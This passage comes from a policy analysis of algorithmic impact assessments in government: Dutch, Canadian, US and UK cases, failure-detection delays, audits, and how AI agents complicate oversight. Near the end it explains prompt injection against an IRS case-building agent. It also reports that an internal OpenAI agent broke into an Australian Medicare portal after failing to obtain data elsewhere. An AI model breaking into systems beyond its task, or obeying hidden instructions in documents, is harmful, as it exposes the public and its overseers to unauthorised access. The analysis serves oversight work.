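Residents may also be able to change a system's purpose, which a bias test does not address. San José, California, ran a pilot in which companies used street images to train software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping. The software was also trained to find tents and vehicles that people were living in, according to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Data & Society was already working with the city's privacy office on an assessment that would let community groups comment on the pilot and influence its scope.

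The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* lists what appears to be the same project as a "Road Safety Conditions Pilot." That narrower purpose wouldn't require the software to look for tents, but the name alone doesn't prove that it has stopped. A change of plan also couldn't be credited to the assessment alone, because a journalist's report on the tent detection had provoked fierce public criticism, which would have put pressure on the city anyway.

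Data & Society has since turned the method into a guide for government staff, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), made with the GovAI Coalition. The toolkit recommends talking to the people a system will affect before the agency adopts it, to uncover false assumptions. In another guide, Data & Society argues that organizations without large technical teams can assess a system this way. That is plausible for deciding whether a city should look for tents at all. But talking to residents won't show how often the software mistakes a delivery van for someone's home, so the city would still need a test. Data & Society is also judging a method it developed, and has an interest in its success.

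### The Dutch pilots

In 2023 the Dutch interior ministry commissioned 16 pilots of the FRAIA. The OECD's policy database lists the initiative as non-binding (*Pilots for the Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms*, 2025). *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reported on 15 of the pilots, including those at the tax office, the border police and several cities. Groups of three to 20 people went through the questions with a moderator, usually in about five hours over two or three days.

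Skeptical participants were pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing from colleagues with different expertise, and one said the discussion had revealed problems the organization needed to act on, even outside the project. In some cases, the group found ethical problems so serious that it had to review the project with the people responsible, although no fundamental right was at stake. Straatman and colleagues do not report that any organization stopped its system.

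Utrecht University, which ran about half the pilots, would not necessarily have known whether a system was stopped or changed. It normally had no access to the completed documents because it was studying the process, not the systems. The organizations had also volunteered, which made a very risky or controversial algorithm less likely to come up. The sessions were often too short to discuss data quality and performance except in the abstract.

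Timing was a bigger obstacle, because almost all the participants brought an algorithm they had already developed or put into use, and the discussion came too late to influence the original design. Some had not decided who would receive the completed assessment or whether anyone would use it to approve or reject the project. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article on 15 of these assessments, offers advice on running them and calls for an informal community in which organizations can share what they learn.

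A later evaluation suggests that completed FRAIAs are often poor. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined 10 of them from five government organizations and interviewed staff. Four were of high quality, but six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Three did not make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. In the section on data and the algorithm, 39% of the answers were incomplete. Teams often answered questions about bias by writing about data quality in general, and some answered questions about data quality by recording who had checked it without saying what the check had found.

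Blijden and colleagues judged whether the answers addressed the questions, but not whether the answers were true. The ministry invited dozens of organizations and only five took part, possibly those most confident in their work. All five said the FRAIA had started an ethical discussion, which organizations said had been rare or absent before. A useful meeting can therefore produce an incomplete document, but an official who reads it later will have little to act on.

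### Changes that leave the failure in place

An assessment can improve a system without fixing its most harmful errors. Several Dutch cities use camera cars that scan the license plates of parked vehicles to check whether the driver has paid or has a permit. One city carried out a FRAIA and protected privacy by ensuring that it cannot link a scanned plate to a person. But the camera does not recognize a disabled parking permit behind the windshield, so permit holders regularly get wrongful fines (van den Berg and van Berkel, 2025, *Algoritmes in actie*). A digital permit linked to the plate solves only part of the problem, because the driver has to register it again in each city and change it when using another car.

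Van den Berg and van Berkel also describe a system that a city did stop. From March 2022 to March 2024, the city used AI to look for violence in camera footage from its nightlife district. The system raised so many false alarms that officers took it less and less seriously, while tips from guards and bar staff were more often right. The supplier insisted that the system was accurate, but it calculated accuracy over every frame of video, and nearly all frames show no violence.

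The two sides could disagree because violence is rare. Suppose 100 of a million frames show violence, and the software detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1,000 peaceful ones. It classifies 99.9% of the frames correctly, yet about 92% of its alarms are false. The FRAIA includes a question about the number of false positives, so a careful team might have noticed the problem before launch. But the city learned about it from two years of use, and nobody has credited an assessment with the decision to stop.

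### Early influence on designs

Amsterdam's experience somewhat supports the argument that assessments improve designs early. The Participation Council's objections led the city to drop age as a variable and reduce the number of variables before the pilot. These changes would not appear in a list of canceled projects.

But the change came from a meeting with residents, not from a form, and the May 2022 test still showed bias against non-Western nationals. The early influence of the FRAIA is even harder to show. Staff told Blijden and colleagues that the assessment may come too late to question whether an algorithm is needed, because by then it already exists. Most of the organizations considered the tool better suited to algorithms still in development. Assessments may well work mainly by shaping designs, but agencies often use them too late to do so.

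The available cases better support the opposing view, that assessments rarely force anyone to act. The British welfare department measured disparities in its Universal Credit model and kept using it, and Amsterdam continued with its system after its residents' council told it to stop. But this evidence is biased toward cases of inaction, because systems that agencies redesign before launch attract little scrutiny.

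No Canadian department appears to have publicly said that an algorithmic impact assessment or a peer review led it to drop or substantially change a project. Departments must publish the final assessment before launch, so a project abandoned during design may leave no public assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could fill this gap by publishing an annual count of abandoned projects and the reasons for each decision.

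### Retired systems in the United States

American agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. Several, including the Labor Department and DHS, retired or paused some uses in 2026.

None of the agencies appears to have said publicly that it found discrimination or a high error rate. Labor's explanation concerned compliance, and an agency can fail to comply because its model is biased or because it has not set up an appeal process. An agency can also stop using a tool because a contract ended or a better product replaced it. Some of the retired systems may well have been harmful, but the public record doesn't show that an assessment found the harm.

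The rule can still protect people, because an untested model can't wrongly flag anyone once an agency switches it off, whatever the agency's reason. But such a stop is not evidence that the assessment can find a flaw. If agencies had to state in their inventories whether a retired use had failed a test, lacked a required document or become unnecessary, outsiders could tell the difference.

### Who can stop a system

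In most places, the organization that wants the system also decides whether to launch it.

| Place | Who decides on the launch | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (2024 draft) | Assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II; deputy head at Level III; Treasury Board at Level IV | The Treasury Board, if a department breaks the rules |
| United States | The agency, which also judges its own compliance | OMB, which reviews agencies' records |
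| Netherlands | The public body; in Amsterdam, the alderman and then the city council | The data protection authority and the courts |
| United Kingdom | The department or police force | The data protection regulator and the courts |
| EU under Article 27, from December 2027 | The organization deploying the system | The national regulator, which receives the results but does not have to approve them |

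In Amsterdam, the outcome depended on who made the decision. If the choice had been De Koning's alone, the project would have continued. He knew the model well and had a reasonable case for more testing, since a larger pilot might have shown that the new bias was only chance. Groot Wassink had less invested in the model and had to answer to the city council. He said other parties there would rightly have criticized him for going ahead. In Canada, by contrast, the official who approves a Level II system normally runs the program that would use it.

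The revised Dutch FRAIA, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Schäfer and colleagues, February 2026), moves a little closer to a formal decision. The project team now advises the responsible official on whether to deploy the algorithm and on what conditions. The official can accept or reject this advice, but it still comes from the people working on the project.

Courts are more independent but act much later. The Dutch court ruled against SyRI about six years after the law behind it took effect, and the British Court of Appeal ruled on the South Wales cameras about three years after police began using them. Both cases depended on someone willing to sue. Regulators can act without a lawsuit, but Sweden's data protection authority opened its inquiry into the parental benefit model 12 years after the model was introduced.

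The person with the power to stop a system also needs a rule for inconclusive results. In Amsterdam, the project had to show that the model did not discriminate, so an inconclusive test was enough to end the project. The British welfare department kept its model running despite clearer evidence of disparities. An agency could set this rule before the pilot by deciding how large a difference between groups it will accept, how many people the test must include, and who will switch the model off if the results are inconclusive.

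## Who finds the failures, and what detection rate the record allows

People outside the agency found nine of ten well-documented failures, and the median delay between first use and public exposure was four years. These figures don't show how often assessments work, because a system that an assessment stops early never becomes a public failure. Nobody has published a detection rate for AIAs. The evidence supports only a rough upper limit on that rate, and only in places that have counted how many of their systems they assessed.

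### How long ten failures took to surface

The table starts with the shortest delays. ArriveCAN's delay runs from the release of the faulty version, not from the app's launch.

| System | First use | Failure public | Delay in years | Who found it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN, Canada | 2022 | 2022 | 0 | Travelers | General AIA, for another function |
| Exam grades, England | 2020 | 2020 | 0 | Students and schools | Equality assessment |
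| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | 2016 | 1 | Recipients who appealed, and public critics | None |
| Universal Credit advances, UK | 2021 | 2024 | 3 | The department's analysts; a legal charity obtained their work | Fairness analysis, after launch |
| South Wales Police cameras | 2017 | 2020 | 3 | A resident, in court | Privacy and equality assessments |
| Swedish parental benefit | 2013 | 2018 | 5 | A government inspectorate | Not known |
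| Dutch childcare benefit | By 2014 | 2019 | At least 5 | Two childcare businesses, then journalists | None known |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | 2020 | 6 | Civil rights groups, in court | Privacy assessment of the law |
| Rotterdam welfare | 2017 | 2023 | 6 | Journalists | Not known |
| Dutch student grants | 2012 | 2023 | 11 | Journalists | None |
| Amsterdam welfare | 2023, pilot only | Before full use | Not counted | The city's analysts | Human rights assessment and bias tests |

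Some of these dates are debatable. Auditors warned in 2021 that Rotterdam's data could produce bias, two years before journalists measured it. Using the earlier date lowers the median to 3.5 years. Dating Robodebt's exposure to 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaged income, raises the median to 4.5 years.

Failures became public much faster when the people affected could see the result. Debt notices, quarantine orders and exam grades went directly to those people, and those three failures became public within about a year. The other seven systems scored or scanned people who usually had no way of knowing it, and their failures took a median of five years to become public.

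The ten cases are not a random sample. Each has a court ruling, an inquiry, an audit or a published test behind it, and such records often exist because an outsider complained, sued or investigated. Concluding from them that outsiders find most failures is therefore partly circular. Seven of the ten systems screened for overpaid or fraudulent benefits. Four are Dutch, which may reflect close scrutiny by Dutch journalists and courts as much as poor performance by Dutch agencies.

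### Two studies of systems that agencies gave up

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues searched for automated systems that government agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or canceled. They asked experts in each country and searched news reports and official documents during 2020. They found 61 systems, studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

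Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the police may never have used. Agencies stopped three of the other 43 systems during development, nine after a pilot and 31 (72%) after putting them into use. Of those 31, 17 had faced critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

The table shows the most common factors in the decisions. One system can have several.

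| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

So governments do notice some failures themselves, but doubts about whether a system did its job were more than twice as common as concerns about privacy or bias. An agency sees the cost of a useless tool in its own budget, while people who are wrongly flagged may never find out why.

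The list of factors does not include impact assessments. This is only weak evidence against algorithmic impact assessments, because the researchers stopped collecting cases in September 2020, five months after Canada's compliance deadline. The closest example of an assessment catching a failure was in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which invited outside researchers to evaluate a predictive policing system during its trial and used the results in deciding not to adopt it.

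In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied what leads organizations to abandon harmful algorithms. They used three AI incident databases and other sources to choose 40 campaigns against public and private systems. In 24 of these, at least one organization had abandoned the algorithm. They preferred cases with plenty of public documents, so quiet cancellations are missing here too.

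They found the same divide as in the ten cases above. Consumer products were withdrawn quickly because users knew they were dealing with an algorithm. An American eating disorders charity announced it was ending its chatbot two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, a predictive policing pilot ran for 20 months before the public learned of it from a research paper.

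Court cases took years. After an algorithm cut people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement. Press coverage could get results much faster. Oregon had been piloting a child welfare tool for four years when it decided to drop it, two weeks after an Associated Press story.

Johnson and colleagues also found that agencies that announced their plans early sometimes dropped an algorithm before it could do harm. Early notice gives outsiders time to run their own tests. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.

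### Five years of hiring data in Barcelona

Both studies started with systems that someone had already criticized or stopped. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined a system still in ordinary use at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Staff there search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and then choose a shortlist by hand. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022, and followed them through seven stages, from the employer's request to its decision.

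Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so the overall result looked fair. The shortlists looked different when Galdón-Clavell separated vacancies by salary and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
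| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, though Spanish law has no such threshold. The ratio for women was below 0.80 for full-time jobs and, narrowly, for jobs with mid-range salaries. The data also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. That could mean the agency was failing to reach them, or only that someone had removed their records.

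The audit can't show who or what caused the gaps. It had no information on candidates' qualifications, and gender was missing from 24% of the records. The platform, the agency's staff and the employers could all have contributed. Galdón-Clavell works for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, which has a commercial interest in her conclusion that agencies need continuous evaluation.

Still, the agency would have struggled to find these gaps by filling in a form, because it didn't record which search terms its staff used and the vendor kept the matching method secret. An assessment done only in 2022 would also have missed the years when women were at the greatest disadvantage. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from roughly 18% to 9%, but the gap shrank even as a share of that rate,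 from about 36% to 14%.

### Why nobody publishes a detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many systems failed and how many of those the assessments caught. Governments know neither number, because early catches often leave no public record and nobody can count undiscovered failures. The known failures tend to be those that affected many people or attracted a determined journalist, and assessments may be better or worse at finding these than other failures.

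An invented example shows how far a simple count can be from the true detection rate. Suppose a government starts 100 projects that would fail, and assessments catch 40 of them before launch, so the true rate is 40%. The other 60 go into use, and 12 of those become public scandals. A researcher who studies only the scandals will find 12 failures and no catches, which gives a detection rate of zero. An official who compares the 40 catches with the 12 scandals will get 40 out of 52, or 77%.

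In the figures from Redden and colleagues, agencies stopped 12 of 43 systems (28%) before full use. That share is not a detection rate, because agencies may have stopped some of the 12 for reasons that did not come from an assessment, such as cost, and the 43 exclude failing systems that agencies were still running.

### Multiplying the four steps

The detection chain can be written as a formula:

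Detection rate = share in scope × share assessed in time × share with accurate answers × share acted on

All the shares are percentages of failing systems, and each one after the first includes only systems that passed the previous step. "Accurate" here means that the answers reveal the failure.

In another hypothetical example, a government has 100 failing systems. Its rules cover 80 of them. It assesses 60% of those in time, which leaves 48. Half of the 48 assessments reveal the failure, which leaves 24, and officials act on half of those. The detection rate is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%, even though every step succeeds at least half the time.

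| Change to the example | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The rules cover every failing system | 15% |
| The government assesses every covered system in time | 20% |
| Every assessment reveals the failure | 24% |
| Officials act on every failure revealed | 24% |
| Each of the four steps works 90% of the time | 66% |

Only 48 of the 100 failing systems have a timely assessment, so the detection rate could not exceed 48% even with perfect answers and perfectly responsive officials.

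That ceiling depends on the completion rate among failing systems, which may differ from the rate among all systems. Suppose a government assesses 64 of its 80 sound systems and 8 of its 20 failing ones. It can report assessing 72% of its systems, but the assessments can catch at most 40% of the failures. Such a gap is plausible because an agency with too few staff to complete an assessment may also have too few to test its software. A government that assessed its riskiest systems first could instead have a higher completion rate among failing systems than among all systems.

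If agencies assess failing systems about as often as others, the completion rate for assessments is a rough ceiling on the share of failures they can catch. By the 2024 counts given earlier, that ceiling was below 50% for Dutch central government and about 25% for Australia's tax office, though neither country had a general AIA requirement at the time. The American figures give no ceiling because they don't separate missing assessments from other missing information.

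New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found that 5% had posted an audit. Others may have completed audits without posting them, so the 5% doesn't measure how many employers completed one. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. That could be because most of the tools were fair or because employers with bad results kept them private.

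No government has comparable figures for the last two steps, the accuracy of the answers and the response to them. The record is therefore enough to set an upper limit on the detection rate in a few places, but not to estimate the rate.

To estimate the detection rate, researchers would have to pick projects at random at the design stage and follow them, since a sample of systems already in use would leave out the ones that assessments had stopped. Several governments would probably have to pool their projects to get a large enough sample. If 10% of projects were going to fail, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 failures. If assessments caught two of those, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 1% to 32%.

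### Environmental predictions checked against outcomes

Environmental assessments are much older, and researchers have compared some of their predictions with what happened. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions about 28 British projects. The researchers could check only 488, mainly because the others were vague, lacked data or depended on time. They judged 383 of these, almost four-fifths, accurate or nearly so, and found only six unpredicted effects.

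This is the most encouraging evidence for impact assessments of any kind. The low number of surprises suggests the assessors usually knew what to look for. But researchers who start from a list of predictions may overlook effects that aren't on it, and these researchers could confirm only 44% of the original 865 predictions.

American mines did worse. *Importance of Improved Geology and Geochemistry to Improving the Environmental Impact Statement* (Maest and Kuipers, 2007) compared predicted and actual water quality at 25 mines. Mining had caused pollution above water quality limits at 76% of them, and the researchers called the predictions "largely unreliable." They had selected the 25 mines, so the percentage may not hold for all major mines that came under the federal environmental law. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines* (Maest and Kuipers) counted 137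 such mines.

Bird deaths at Spanish wind farms show that even careful measurement can fail to predict harm. Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues, in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, used surveys of 53 proposed sites near the Strait of Gibraltar, where observers had counted 291,278 birds in more than 7,000 hours. Companies built on 20 of the sites, and staff then searched daily for dead birds. A site's predicted risk had no clear relationship with the number of birds that died there.

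The surveys measured risk for a whole wind farm, but the risk depends heavily on where each turbine stands. Similarly, Barcelona's overall hiring figures did not show differences between types of job. If an assessment of a government model reports one error rate for everyone, it could miss differences between groups.

The bird surveys may still have prevented the worst farms, because authorities approved only the sites that looked less dangerous. Nobody can count the birds that would have died at the 33 rejected sites. Ferrer and colleagues recognized that this selection could also have hidden a relationship between predicted risk and deaths. Researchers who study AIAs face the same problem with projects that agencies abandon.

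These comparisons were possible because the assessments contained predictions that someone could check later. AIA teams could write such predictions too. The agency in the earlier housing benefit example could predict that no more than 40% of the households it investigates will turn out to have done nothing wrong, and that this share will not exceed 50% for any group. An auditor could check both numbers after a year, which would be much harder to do with a prediction that the effects will be "moderate".

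Such checks may take a long time to be done. Earthworks' *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements* reproduces a preface in which the researchers on the mining study wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic comparison of predicted and actual water quality at mines. The American environmental law had been in force for more than three decades by then, while Canada's AIA requirement is six years old.

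### Fewer people to look for failures

Until such comparisons exist, governments depend largely on outsiders to find what assessments miss, and some of those outsiders are losing staff. In the United States, inspectors general, who work inside federal agencies but audit them independently, found that test records were missing at the IRS and rejected the SBA's low rating of its fraud pilot.

*Oversight diminished* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) found that inspector general offices in Cabinet departments lost an average of 19% of their staff between December 2024 and May 31, 2026. The Treasury's office had lost 31%, the Education Department's 28% and the housing department's 25%. The president had also fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet department inspectors general. Government Executive (2026) reported that the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted a decline of about 12% across all inspector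 general offices. The Partnership's figure is higher partly because it came later, and perhaps also because it weights small and large offices equally.

Watchdog offices lost some staff through layoffs and others through a program that paid federal workers for months if they agreed to resign, according to a report by House Democrats described in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). The Partnership for Public Service found that Congress had, on average, declined to cut the offices' funding since fiscal 2024, despite repeated requests from the administration.

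The offices are also issuing fewer reports. From October 2025 through March 2026, they published an average of 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in a typical half-year between 2020 and 2024. Part of this drop may be temporary. The 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of that period, so an office that closed for the whole shutdown could have fallen behind without losing any staff. The staff losses will last longer. The report counts cover all subjects, so they don't show how many audits of AI the offices have dropped.

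Fewer audits could make assessments appear to work better than they do. In the invented example with 100 failing projects, the official counted 40 catches and 12 known scandals, for a rate of 77%. If auditors and journalists had the resources to expose only six scandals, the official's figure would rise to 87%, even though the assessments still caught 40 failures.

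## What changes when the government system is an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting with limited human direction. The American and Canadian governments are starting to try agents on office work such as reading letters and preparing files. Agents will probably make every step of the detection chain harder, although they can also leave detailed records that make some failures easier to find. Both conclusions are largely inferences from how agents work and how older systems failed, because no auditor appears to have published a review of an impact assessment for a government agent.

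### Agents that governments are trying out

The IRS is piloting an agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, according to Bracken's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). The agency already uses machine learning to find unusual tax returns, then compares them with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of this area, said in November that after this screening, the agent would organize the correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarize the pages the taxpayer sends in, and "build a case." An employee would then make the decision.

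The agent could therefore read, summarize and assemble a file without approval, but could not rule on it. Clifford gave no launch date, and it is unclear whether the pilot involves real taxpayers yet.

Less is known about Canada's agents. The Public Service Commission, which oversees federal hiring, presented an "AI Travel Agent" at a March 2026 event for government finance staff, according to slides from FMI (2026), the professional institute that held the event. The name doesn't show whether the tool books trips or only answers questions about the travel rules. GCcollab's *The DiploAgent*, a set of slides on a Canadian government wiki, describes an agent for diplomats that would respond to a news event by writing a media summary or updating a briefing note. It is unclear whether any diplomats use it.

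The IRS agent and DiploAgent both prepare documents for people to use. That makes them less dangerous than an agent that can stop a payment, but a person who relies on a bad summary can still make a bad decision.

### Official guidance

In May 2026 the Government of Canada published its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which advises federal employees who use or build agents. The guide illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. The last column of the table applies these levels to the invented housing benefit agency.

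| Level | Scheduling a meeting | Handling housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations | Lists households whose records look inconsistent |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval | Drafts a letter asking for payslips; a caseworker sends it |
| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting, logs its actions and notifies the user | Sends the letter and files the reply |
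| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Reschedules within set limits when people's availability changes; refers exceptions to a person | Suspends the payment if no reply arrives; refers unclear cases to a caseworker |

At levels 3 and 4, the agent acts before anyone has approved the particular action. The guide recommends that a person confirm any step that changes something, such as sending a message, spending money or updating a record, unless its impact is demonstrably low and it is trivially easy to reverse. Moving a meeting would usually meet both conditions, but suspending someone's rent money would not.

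The Government of Canada also advises departments to give each agent a short list of permitted data, tools and actions, and a clear label, such as "draft only." A named employee should be accountable for the agent, and staff should be able to switch it off from outside. The agent should not be able to alter the log of its own actions. This advice is sensible but, unlike the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, it is not binding. Employees have to work out whether the directive applies to their agent.

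In the United States, OMB's April 2025 memorandum covers agents because it defines AI broadly. The definition comes, as GAO notes, from a 2019 defense law that lists software agents as an example. But the memorandum requires the same practices for an agent as for a model that only produces scores, so an agency could complete all of them without recording which actions the agent can take on its own.

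### A general assistant has no single decision to assess

Assessments are easiest to write when a system has one job, such as choosing which households to investigate. A general assistant might summarize benefit files and draft speeches, and nobody can list in advance everything staff will ask it to do. Canada's questionnaire has one scored question about the decision, and a team assessing a general assistant could plausibly check every box or none.

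The American test has a similar problem. The Energy Department decided that Copilot Studio was not high-impact, but that decision shows nothing about the risk of the assistants staff may later build with it. Outsiders may not know that an agency has such a tool, because, according to GAO, agencies can leave some common commercial products out of their public inventories.

An agent with a narrow job could also go unassessed. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but Clifford distinguished between detecting fraud and helping employees resolve cases faster. The IRS has not stated this position, but it might argue, as HHS did about its software for notices on migrant children, that the agent only prepares information.

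Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives a hypothetical example of what could go wrong. The IRS holds a woman's tax return to check her identity. She explains that she has moved and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. In its summary, the agent writes only that she provided address documents. The employee reads the summary and keeps the hold in place, and the woman can't tell whether anyone saw her employer's letter. It is not publicly known whether IRS employees would get the original pages with the summary.

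Canada's directive would treat this case more sensibly, because it covers tools that summarize files for officers. Some cases would still be awkward. For example, the Canadian guide suggests using an agent to check whether applications are complete, retrieve files and summarize them. The directive would not cover the completeness check on its own, so a department would have to assess the whole agent or split its work into separate tasks.

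Assessing each use separately seems better for general assistants too. The IRS already defines a use case as the application of an AI technique to a particular business need, so an assistant that serves five needs should have five entries and five ratings. This works only if the agency restricts the assistant to the listed tasks. Otherwise an employee could give it a sixth task that nobody has assessed.

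### Changes after approval

An agency that approves an agent in March may have a substantially different one by June. The vendor could replace the underlying model, or a manager could let the agent send letters instead of only drafting them. These changes may take a few minutes, and they don't look like a new project that would need its own assessment.

How agencies buy AI adds to the problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four departments and agencies. Officials told the auditors that they buy AI as a service, with the vendor continually supplying outputs. Some companies introduced AI to agencies that had not set out a specific requirement for it. GAO did not study agents separately, but a vendor can probably change a service it runs more easily than software the agency has installed. An ordinary product could also gain an agent in an update,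 long after the agency decided it needed no assessment.

Canadian departments must update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. For agents, a Government of Canada guide recommends reassessing the risks if the tools, data sources, permissions, scope or relevant law changes. That list doesn't include a change of underlying model. The guide recommends occasional spot checks for a gradual decline in quality, but a new model can change an agent's behavior suddenly, so changing the model should also prompt a reassessment.

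### Testing for rare failures

An accurate description of an agent may not reveal how it will fail. In one of the Canadian guide's invented case studies, a department intends an agent only to draft replies and route requests from the public. But the department's ticketing software automatically closes a request after certain routing actions. During a busy period the agent starts to trigger these closures, and some people don't get the help they asked for. The team could honestly have described the agent as "draft only" in an assessment. It would have had to test the agent with the ticketing software to find the fault.

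Finding a rare failure also takes many test cases. Suppose the IRS agent omits a decisive document in one of every 1,000 cases. A test of 300 cases would have a 74% chance (0.999^300) of missing the problem. The IRS would need to test about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 runs show no failure | Chance that 3,000 runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expected failures in a million cases |
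|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Less than 0.1% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | About 30,000 | 100 |

Small error rates are more of a problem for AI agents than for older systems because agents' errors can accumulate over many steps. If an agent takes 30 steps in each case and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error at each step, about 3% of its cases will contain at least one. A vendor could still truthfully report that the agent completes 99.9% of steps without a serious error. Many vendors already give agencies test reports with few details, so an agency should ask for the failure rate per completed case.

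The table also assumes that failures occur at random and that testers recognize each one. But some failures occur only with unusual input. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a document so that an AI reading it will follow them. Testing an agent on 3,000 ordinary letters would not reveal this weakness. The IRS's AI agent would read pages from people the agency suspects of fraud, some of whom would have a reason to hide such instructions. The Canadian guide recommends testing agents with deliberately hostile content for this reason.

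A thorough test can take a lot of staff time. If a caseworker needs 10 minutes to check each result, checking 3,000 takes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. The agency would have to repeat much of the testing after fixing a failure, because the fix could introduce a new one.

### Damage before a review

Suppose the housing agency lets an agent suspend payments, and at 5 p.m. on a Friday a fault makes it start suspending one household's payment every minute. By 9 a.m. on Monday it has suspended 3,840. An assessment may have identified this exact risk, but that would not help the households if an official reviewed the agent's work only on Mondays.

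Older systems could also do harm quickly. A simple program can send thousands of debt notices in a day, but officials chose that action in advance. An agent may combine its permitted actions in a way nobody planned, so its designers may not have a safeguard ready.

The Canadian guide recommends limits on how often an agent can act. A limit of 50 suspensions in any 24 hours would cap the damage that weekend at 150 households. The limit works even if nobody knows what the fault is, so it is especially useful against failures that testing missed.

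Requiring a person to approve every suspension would protect people even better, but only if that person has time to examine each case. An employee with 200 cases to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The Canadian guide warns of reviewer fatigue and tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and who will provide it.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

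An incident in Australia shows how long it can take a government to learn what an agent has done. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. No Australian agency had chosen to use the agent or had any reason to assess it, so the breach is evidence about reporting delays but not about how well AIAs work.

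OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent tried to get unpublished data from another health agency and failed. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

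| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
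| September 24 at the latest | The government has made the breach public | 97 |

The last date comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), which also reports that the prime minister criticized OpenAI's response. Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI, which took up to 54 days to notice and document the breach, then at least another 29 to report it.

The government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for about 35 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

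An agency that buys an agent should get faster warning than this, because it has a contract with the vendor and can watch its own systems. But if the vendor runs the agent and keeps the logs, the agency may still depend on the vendor to notice and report problems. This is an inference from one unusual case.

### How logs and AI reviewers could help

Agents could also be easier to audit than the systems and people they replace. A caseworker who skips a page of a letter usually leaves no trace. The Canadian guide recommends logging an agent's tools, actions, approvals and main inputs and outputs. In Thornhill's example, an auditor with such a log and the employer's letter could check whether the agent had opened the letter and whether the summary mentioned it.

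A second AI system could check every case an agent handles, while people usually have time to check only a small sample. If the agent makes a serious error in 100 of 100,000 cases, a small sample could miss all 100 errors.

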